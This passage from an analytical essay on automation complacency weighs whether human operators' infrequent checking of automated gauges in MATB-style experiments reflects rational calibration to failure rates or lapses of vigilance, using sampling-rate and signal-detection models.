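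Such correlations don't show that trust determines looking, because frequent looking could itself lead people to report low trust. People who look often catch more failures, and catching failures lowers trust, as it did in the near-perfect experiment.

Trust ratings can also fail to predict how much people use automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a test with 17 military aviators on a later version of MATB. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how they used the automation. When their workload was high, they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on. The sample was small, and because the study did not measure looking, it bears only indirectly on monitoring.

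A weak link between trust and looking does little to undermine the case for calibration. Calibration requires people to adjust how often they look according to the automation's reliability and their workload, and they may do this without being able to report it on a ten-point scale.

### What an operator could have learned

An operator can match their looking to everything they have seen and still be far from the rate that the true failure probability warrants. Suppose a system has run for n cycles without failing. If it fails with probability p in each cycle, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

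p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 faultless cycles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 3% per cycle. A system that fails once in every 100 cycles on average would get through 100 cycles without a failure 37% of the time. The operator would need to see about 3,000 faultless cycles to lower the bound to 0.1%.

This uncertainty can greatly change the optimal sampling rate. If automation faces 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, as in MATB, it takes about an hour to handle 100 in a row without error. That record is consistent with a failure rate of 3%, of about 1% (the estimate from Laplace's rule), or of 0.2%. If the window is ten seconds, looks are random, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 looks, the operator should look every 4.8 seconds on average at the 3% rate, every 10.4 seconds at about 1%, and not at all at 0.2%.

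An observer who wants the lowest expected cost would use the middle figure, because the cost of misses in this model is proportional to the failure rate, so only the average estimate matters. A regulator might prefer the upper bound in case the system is worse than its record. Even the middle figure probably understates the value of looking, because the cost models leave out the evidence about the failure rate that an operator gains, and can use later, from a look that finds nothing wrong.

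MATB participants had a harder problem, because they learned only about the failures they caught. In the earlier table for a fixed window (w = 10 seconds, k = 1, M = 100), an observer who knows that there are 18 failures an hour misses 20% of them. An observer who assumes that the failures they catch are the only ones will underestimate the rate, look less, and catch fewer still, until their miss rate settles at about 28%, which is not much worse.

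When there are nine failures an hour, an observer who knows the failure rate looks every 10.9 seconds and misses 40% of them. An observer who starts by looking that often, but counts only the failures they catch, would estimate 5.4 an hour. If they then looked at the best rate for that estimate, they would miss two thirds of the actual nine and lower their estimate to three an hour. That is too few to make looking worthwhile, so they would stop. In this model, an observer who counts only caught failures eventually stops looking whenever a fully informed observer, looking at the optimal rate, would miss more than a quarter of failures.

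The observer could correct their count of failures by allowing for the ones they must have missed. Someone who looks every 10.9 seconds on average, and knows that failures last ten seconds, can work out that they catch about 60% and scale up their count. But they would have to know how long failures last, and someone who never hears about a miss has little chance of finding out.

An observer who has stopped looking is complacent when judged against the true failure rate, but when judged against what they could have learned, they have made a mistake in inference that is very easy to make without feedback. The experimenters removed that cause for the drone pilots by telling them about their misses. The pilots' behaviour therefore doesn't suggest that a lack of feedback leads to too little looking in people who have to find failures unprompted.

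### The freedom to choose costs

The main objection to the calibration account is that it may be impossible to refute. If an analyst is free to decide how much a miss matters, almost any sampling rate can be called optimal. Rearranging the formula for random looks and a fixed window gives the value of a miss, measured in looks, at which a given rate r is best:

M/k = exp(rw)/(λw)

For any sampling rate above zero, some weighting of misses against looks makes that rate optimal. The two groups in the 1993 experiment faced an average of about 4.5 failures per ten-minute block. The constant-reliability group's 33% detection was optimal if a miss mattered as much as 20 looks, and the variable-reliability group's 82% was optimal if it mattered as much as 74. At half a second per look, those are 10 and 37 seconds of looking. Neither value is absurd, and the published instructions don't rule out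 either one.

An analyst has the same freedom in choosing which beliefs to attribute to an operator. The best rate depends on the product of λ and M, so someone who thinks a failure is half as likely will look exactly as often as someone who thinks it matters half as much, and the analyst can't tell them apart just from how often they look. An analyst who infers costs from how often people look, and then uses those costs to call the looking rational, is arguing in the same kind of circle that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised in explanations by complacency.

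Researchers can avoid this by fixing the payoffs before monitoring begins. They can pay participants a stated amount for each failure caught and for each second on target, then compute the optimum from those figures. The typing and steering experiment described earlier used this method for two manual tasks. It is a real test because people can fail it, as participants did in the sampling experiment based on Sheridan's model. Its weakness is that the stakes are a few euros rather than the safety of an aircraft, so people who monitor well for money might not monitor the same way at work.

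Another test doesn't require agreement on the value of a miss. In the random-look model, doubling either the failure rate or the loss from a miss should raise the best rate of looking by ln(2)/w, whatever M and k are, provided that the person was already looking and the cost of a look stays the same. With a ten-second window, that is about four more looks a minute, and the share of failures missed should halve. If two tasks with the same window share a fixed number of looks, the same doubling at one task should widen the difference between their rates by ln(2)/w. If a person's rate of looking did not change after such a doubling, it would be hard to call that person calibrated, whatever costs an analyst assumed.

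The studies of alerts partly meet this standard. Looking changed in the predicted direction when reliability differed between groups, but not when it differed between displays watched by the same person. Wickens and colleagues' comparison with unaided pilots found the opposite of what was predicted, and choosing a different value for a miss can't explain this, because the instructions and the failures were the same for both groups. These studies varied reliability without setting a penalty for misses, so they provide little evidence about whether people change their looking by the right amount.

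An analyst who can't determine the payoffs can still report a range of optima. The next table gives such a range for the two halves of the 1993 constant-reliability group, assuming random looks that always reveal a failure.

| Cost of a miss, in looks | Best average time between looks, 2 failures per block | Best average time between looks, 7 failures per block |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Never look | 9.3 seconds |
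| 50 | 20 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| 100 | 8.3 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| 500 | 3.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The group's estimated rate of one look every 25 seconds was too low for participants with two failures per block if missing a failure mattered more than making about 45 looks, and for those with seven if it mattered more than making about 13. A reader who thinks missing a gauge failure mattered at least as much as making 50 looks can conclude that both halves of the group were complacent, and a reader who disagrees can dispute that weighting. These thresholds are more informative than a single optimum, such as the 4.3 seconds in Bagheri and Jamieson's model, which depends on a weighting that readers may not share.

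### The operator's costs and the public's

The person who decides whether to look rarely suffers all the harm from a miss. Pilots on board an aircraft are exposed to the danger along with their passengers, but air traffic controllers and the pilots of unmanned aircraft are not. Operators do make most of the effort of looking, and their employers may judge them on the other work that looking interrupts. An operator can therefore be well calibrated to their own losses and still look far less often than the public would want.

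Suppose failures come at 1.8 an hour and stay correctable for ten seconds. An operator who loses as much from a miss as from 100 looks should never check. If the people affected would lose ten times as much from a miss, the best policy for them is to have the operator look every 6.2 seconds on average, which misses 20% of failures. When the public's loss from a miss is q times the operator's, the best rates differ by ln(q)/w, where w is the time a failure stays correctable, as long as both rates are above zero. The gap is therefore widest for failures that are correctable only briefly.

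The public also loses when an operator neglects other work. A controller who checked a conflict aid every few seconds might handle the rest of the traffic badly, putting passengers on those aircraft at risk. Passengers benefit from a higher sampling rate than the operator's own payoffs justify, but not from the highest possible rate.

An analyst who calls reduced looking rational has to say whose losses went into the calculation. If operators look as often as their own losses warrant, but the public needs them to look more often, training them to estimate the failure rate better will not solve the problem. Employers could instead give more credit for checks that find nothing, or take away some of the other work that competes with checking.

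## The case that monitoring fails for lack of vigilance

According to the calibration account, operators miss failures because they are sensibly looking elsewhere. According to a rival account, their attention weakens or lapses, so they would miss failures even if they checked the automation at the best possible rate.

Vigilance is the readiness to notice rare, unpredictable changes. Norman Mackworth's wartime work on radar operators showed that it declines over time, and Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, describe this vigilance decrement as one of the most robust findings in attention research. The decrement also appears when people monitor automation. People who supervised a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when the experimenters made the monitoring more demanding.

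To catch a failure, an operator must look while it is visible and notice it. Calibration mainly explains why operators don't look in time, while the vigilance account can explain why they look but don't notice the failure. Some experiments on complacency tried to separate the two by moving the gauges closer to where people were already looking.

### Moving the gauges

In the early MATB experiments, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the centre, so participants may have neglected the gauges because of their position. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*. Twelve non-pilots did the usual three tasks in four half-hour sessions over two days. The automation's reliability was constant at 87.5% for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. The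 automation then stopped working completely for the last 20 minutes.

The constant-reliability group again monitored poorly and the variable-reliability group did not. Singh and colleagues found no sign that either group traded performance on one task for another, or accuracy for speed. They concluded that a central position does not prevent poor monitoring.

This shows that the position of the gauges isn't the whole explanation, but it does little to support the vigilance account. A person still has to look away from the target to read a gauge in the centre of the screen. Moving the gauges there saves only part of the eye movement, which is a small part of a half-second look. In the random-look model with a fixed window, the optimal share of failures missed is proportional to the time each look takes away from the target. If moving the gauges cut that time by 10%, a group that optimally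 missed 67% of failures would miss 60%, and an experiment with six people per group could hardly detect the difference.

The 1997 design also lost a useful control, because the two groups no longer faced similar numbers of failures. The whole constant group now had the more reliable automation, so if malfunctions came equally often in both groups, the automation failed 2.25 times as often in the variable group. A calibrated observer in that group should therefore have looked about five more times per minute, and missed less than half as large a share of failures, than one in the constant group. The calibration reply succeeds here because both accounts predict the result.

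Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the tracking task, so that participants steering the target were already looking at the right part of the display. Detection was still poorer under automation than under manual control. Overlapping displays might make a displaced pointer harder to see, but they should do so under manual control too.

Defenders of calibration can reply that people ration attention as well as eye movements. Someone can follow a moving target and take in almost nothing about a pointer drawn on top of it. Reading the pointer properly takes attention away from steering even if the eyes do not move, so on this view it makes sense to check the gauges less often when failures are rare.

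This reply shows that Duley and colleagues' result is compatible with calibration, but it gives up the measurement that made Moray's definition testable. Judged by gaze alone, a participant whose eyes never left the superimposed display was looking as often as possible. To call that participant complacent or eutactic, a researcher would have to measure checks that an eye tracker can't record. The experiment is therefore good evidence that counting directed looks is not enough, whichever account is right.

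### Manual detection as a baseline

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) varied the reliability of the automation and found that detection stayed below the manual level even when reliability was low. This seems hard to explain as a sensible response to reliable automation.

But a calibrated observer would also detect a smaller share of failures when automation leaves fewer to find, so manual performance is not the optimum for monitoring automation. The random-look model predicts how large the difference should be. If an optimal observer misses 10% of malfunctions under manual control, then with the same costs that observer should miss 13% of the failures left by automation that is 25% reliable, 20% when it is 50% reliable, and 80% when it is 87.5% reliable.

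The reply therefore answers the finding that detection was below the manual level, taken on its own, but it implies that the shortfall should be small when reliability is low. If people caught 90% of malfunctions by hand and only half of those missed by automation that was 25% reliable, the rarity of malfunctions would not explain the difference. The instructions might explain it if they gave the other tasks priority under automation, as they did in 1993. A fair comparison with manual performance would require people to have the same priorities in both conditions.

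### A single failure, early or late

In most MATB experiments, the automation failed every few minutes, much more often than a good autopilot does. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made it fail only once. Only about half of the participants who had several tasks to do caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session.

The lower detection of late failures looks like a vigilance decrement, which makes it the most direct evidence for the vigilance account among the four studies. But by the time of a late failure, participants have also seen more evidence that the automation is reliable. If malfunctions came as often as in the 1993 experiment, a participant would have seen the automation handle about 8 by the fifth minute and 40 by the twenty-fifth. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the automation fails on the next malfunction would then be 1 in 10 at the fifth minute and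 1 in 42 at the twenty-fifth. An optimal observer using these estimates should miss about four times as large a share of failures late in the session, or stop looking altogether.

The overall miss rate doesn't settle whether monitoring was complacent either. If one failure occurs in half an hour and stays visible for ten seconds, missing it half the time is optimal for someone who considers a miss as bad as having to make about 360 looks, or three minutes of looking. That value isn't absurd for a gauge in a laboratory game.

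The calibration reply shows that the experiment can't decide between the accounts, but it doesn't show that participants were calibrated. Time on task and evidence of reliability increased together, so separating them requires a different design. One option is to tell people the true failure rate before they start, so that they learn little from a run of faultless minutes. Another is to give them a rest in the middle, which should restore attention if it had weakened but provides no new evidence about the automation.

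In their replication, Bagheri and Jamieson found that the constant-high group's looking recovered, which fits neither account neatly. If attention wore out, the group's gaps between looks should have kept growing, or grown again in each session if the pauses between sessions restored attention. A calibrated observer who saw reliability stay the same also had no obvious reason to look more often, unless they had begun to suspect that they were missing failures.

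### Looking without seeing

Overlooking a failure while looking straight at it seems to be better evidence of failed attention. Some of the Berlin students who accepted a false diagnosis had opened every reading that could have exposed it. In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with three automated displays, participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, although both happened on the same displays. This also suggests that looking is only part of the explanation. A false alarm draws a person's attention to something they can then judge, but they have to notice a miss without any prompt.

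However, a person can fail to respond to a displaced pointer without a lapse in vigilance. MATB's pointers move all the time, so a single look is uncertain evidence, and the person has to decide how far from the middle a pointer must be before they press the key. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, separates this criterion from sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell a displaced pointer from a normal one.

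Suppose that readings from a displaced pointer average d′ standard deviations from normal ones, and that p is the probability that the pointer is displaced at the moment of a look. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the best criterion, measured from the normal average, is

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

The second term grows as failures become rarer, so a good observer demands stronger evidence. The table applies this to the number of malfunctions left to the participant per ten-minute block in the 1993 experiment. It treats the four gauges as one, assumes each malfunction lasts ten seconds, and sets d′ at 2.

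| Malfunctions left to the person per block | Chance that the pointer is displaced at a given look | Displaced pointers reported, per look | Normal pointers reported by mistake, per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (manual control) | 26.7% | 69% | 6.6% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 50% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 25% | 0.4% |

An ideal observer who looked equally often in all three conditions would respond to far fewer displaced pointers when the automation was more reliable. On these assumptions, the observer would see the pointer on a failed gauge and reasonably judge it to be normal. An eye tracker would record looks at the gauge followed by no key press, which a researcher might mistake for looking without seeing.

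False alarms help distinguish a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. In the table, the stricter criterion reduces both correct reports and false alarms. If the criterion stayed where it was under manual control and d′ fell from 2 to 1, correct reports would drop from 69% to 31% but false alarms would stay at 6.6%. Researchers who record only detections can't tell which change occurred.

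Making the displacement larger should eventually overcome both a strict criterion and poor sensitivity, but not a lapse, because someone whose mind is elsewhere takes in nothing. An experimenter can therefore vary the size of the displacement and plot the share detected. If detection levels off at 90% even for pointers that nobody could mistake for normal, lapses probably explain the remaining 10%, provided that the person was looking at the gauge.

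Calibration is thus consistent with a shift in the criterion, and may even require one. Lost sensitivity and lapses are better evidence for the vigilance account. The reported results of the four experiments mainly show whether people detected failures, so they could reflect a criterion shift, lost sensitivity or lapses.

### Theories of the vigilance decrement

Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines. Resource theory, which dates back to Daniel Kahneman's work in 1973, treats attention as a limited supply that people divide among tasks and gradually use up. This explains why monitoring suffers when there are other tasks to do. But Sharpe and Tyndall point out that it doesn't fully explain why performance can fall so soon after a task starts, or recover so quickly after a short break or a change in the task's demands.

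Resource theory also has trouble explaining the main MATB result. If monitoring simply drained attention, the constant and variable groups in the 1993 study should both have run short of attention, since their work was so similar. A supporter could argue that changes in reliability kept the variable group alert, but that explanation relies on something other than how much attention was available.

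According to mindlessness theory, which Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997, repetition makes people respond automatically and stop thinking about the task. Like Langer's idea, the theory naturally explains why varying the reliability should help. But Sharpe and Tyndall note that it does not easily explain declines in complex, engaging tasks. It should also predict poor monitoring when people have nothing to do but watch gauges, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that detection was very efficient in that condition.

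In 2015, David Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise, resource-control theory. It holds that the executive control that keeps attention on the task and suppresses competing thoughts weakens, while attention itself does not run out. This could explain how someone can look at a gauge while thinking about something else. It does not by itself explain why variable reliability should help people maintain that control.

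The opportunity-cost model, which Robert Kurzban and colleagues published in 2013, is much closer to calibration. In this model, the mind continually compares the benefits of staying on a task with those of doing something else. As the alternatives become more attractive, attention shifts, even when the stakes are high. This resembles the comparison in the cost models, except that the alternatives may include daydreaming as well as steering a target.

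A decline in attention over time does not by itself refute calibration. If the opportunity-cost model is right, some of the vigilance decrement that researchers measure arises because people weigh the benefits of attending against the drawbacks, though not necessarily accurately. They may overvalue relief from boredom or give too little weight to a rare disaster. The calibration and vigilance accounts conflict more clearly if resource theory is right, because then a person can be unable to attend despite wanting to and having good reason to.

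### Whether unbroken attention is possible

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that no one can be perfectly vigilant. They cite evidence that activity in the brain networks involved in attention fluctuates during sustained tasks, that perception rises and falls several times a second, and that brief lapses and microsleeps become more common as a task goes on, even during normal wakefulness. They also cite a theory that people must periodically refresh their memory of what they are trying to do, which interrupts the task.

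Elite soldiers and experienced meditators appear to be exceptions because they can sustain attention for unusually long periods, and the drug modafinil reduces the decrement even in well-rested people. Sharpe and Tyndall reply that such people manage their attention better but still show fluctuations when researchers examine them closely. Their reply seems right, although perfect vigilance is such a demanding standard that almost any fluctuation would confirm their argument.

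The argument is less informative about complacency, because a monitor doesn't need perfect vigilance. A rhythm of four cycles per second completes two cycles during a half-second look and 40 during MATB's ten-second window, so such brief dips are very unlikely to make someone miss a ten-second failure. The lapses that matter last for seconds or minutes, and a test of complacency should consider how often they occur.

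Sharpe and Tyndall's examples from practice bear more directly on that question. They cite studies in which trained lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes, regardless of experience. They also cite work suggesting that industrial operators can keep direct control of a process for up to 45 minutes before the decline justifies more technological support. These figures need not conflict, since they cover different jobs and standards, but they show that it is hard to predict performance on a particular task from a general claim about attention.

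They also report an analysis by the US National Transportation Safety Board in which vigilance failures contributed to about 20% of aviation incidents. Such figures have the same weakness as counts of complacency, because investigators may be inferring poor vigilance from the fact that someone missed something.

Sharpe and Tyndall recommend giving routine monitoring to machines and leaving people to interpret unusual events. This is probably sensible for many jobs, but the problem MATB was meant to study remains, because the monitoring machine can also fail and someone has to notice when it does.

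### An optimum for people whose attention lapses

An analyst could account for imperfect attention in the benchmark by asking how often a person with those limits should look. The best policy available to that person is called a bounded optimum. It differs from the optimum for an ideal observer, and the difference depends on how attention fails.

In the first case, each look has only a probability q of revealing a failure, independently of the other looks. In the random-look model with a fixed window, the total cost per second becomes

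λM exp(−rqw) + kr

and at the best rate

share missed = k/(λMqw)

r = ln(λMqw/k)/(qw)

The table uses the earlier values of λ = 0.005 per second, w = 10 seconds, k = 1 and M = 100.

| Chance that a look reveals a failure | Best average time between looks | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2 seconds | 20% |
| 75% | 5.7 seconds | 27% |
| 50% | 5.5 seconds | 40% |
| 25% | 11.2 seconds | 80% |
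| 20% or less | Never look | 100% |

When attention weakens a little, the person should look slightly more often to compensate, but if it weakens a lot, each look achieves so little that they should look less often and eventually stop. Someone who looks less and less over a long session might therefore be responding optimally to failing attention, in which case their vigilance is poor and their looking is still rational.

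In the second case, attention fails in long lapses. Suppose that a share ℓ of failures falls entirely within periods when the person keeps looking but takes nothing in, and that every look outside those periods works. More frequent looking can't rescue the failures that fall within lapses. At the best rate, the share missed is

ℓ + k/(λMw)

If ℓ is 10%, the person in the table's first row should look every 6.6 seconds instead of every 6.2, and will miss 30% of failures instead of 20%. An eye tracker would barely detect the difference in how often the person looks.

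A bounded optimum can include a lapse rate, ℓ, but researchers have to measure it separately. If they estimate ℓ from the same misses the model is supposed to explain, the model can fit any number of misses. Jokinen and his colleagues faced a similar difficulty with drivers who were slower than their model. Researchers could estimate ℓ from a separate test with unmistakable signals, then keep it fixed when judging how well someone monitored the automation.

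Part of the dispute would then be about words, since someone who monitors as well as their attention allows is optimal by one standard but not by the other. The cause of a miss would still matter in practice. Changing the payoffs or the other tasks should help if the operator sensibly chose to look elsewhere, while an operator who had a lapse needs rest, a shorter shift or an alarm. An operator can also be responsible for a lapse without having chosen badly where to look, for example by skipping a scheduled break while doing everything else as well as possible.

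### Parasuraman and Manzey's answer to Moray

Parasuraman and Manzey include a benchmark for monitoring in their working definition of complacency, but they give attention the central role in explaining why people fall short of it. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention, and that personal characteristics, the situation and the automation all influence this allocation.

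This position is reasonable because Moray's criterion is only a way to decide whether monitoring was inadequate. Evidence about attention is about why it was inadequate, so it can't refute the criterion.

The definition concerns how often a person monitors, so it is harder to apply to someone who looks without seeing. If monitoring means directing the eyes, someone who looks often but absorbs nothing is not complacent, even if they miss every failure. If monitoring includes paying attention, that person may be complacent, but researchers then need to measure attention as well as gaze. This problem arises with Duley and colleagues' superimposed gauges and with the Berlin verification score, which counts opened readings.

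### Predictions on which the accounts differ

The easiest way to separate the accounts experimentally is to hold the task and the operator's knowledge constant over time. Suppose participants know the true failure rate, failures arrive at that rate throughout, and participants learn about every miss. A calibrated observer with stable attention should then look about as often in the last ten minutes as in the first. If detection still falls, and recovers after a break, weakening attention is the better explanation. If detection stays level, the decline in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment probably came from participants learning that the automation was reliable.

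The opportunity-cost model could still explain the result of this test, since boredom could make daydreaming more attractive as time passes. Changing the payoffs helps to address this. Under the second bounded model, suppose that a person misses 30% of failures, 10% because of long lapses and 20% because of how often they sensibly choose to look. If the experimenter raises the penalty for a miss tenfold, the misses due to that choice should fall to 2%, leaving 12% in total. A calibrated person without lapses would go from 20% to 2%.

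An experimenter could try several penalties and plot the share missed against 1/M. For penalties high enough to make looking worthwhile, the model predicts a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ℓ, the share that would be missed however high the penalty. If higher penalties also made people concentrate harder, the line would bend downwards near the axis, and the misses that disappeared would have been avoidable. Sharpe and Tyndall claim that some lapses persist even with maximum motivation, which implies that the line should still meet the axis above zero.

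The remaining test concerns failures that people miss while looking at them. Researchers would need to superimpose the gauges on the tracking task or use an eye tracker, vary how far the pointers move, and record false alarms as well as detections. If people miss only small displacements and make fewer false alarms as the automation becomes more reliable, they are probably adjusting their criterion for reporting a failure. If they look directly at a pointer at the end of its scale and still don't press the key, choosing better times to look would not have helped them.
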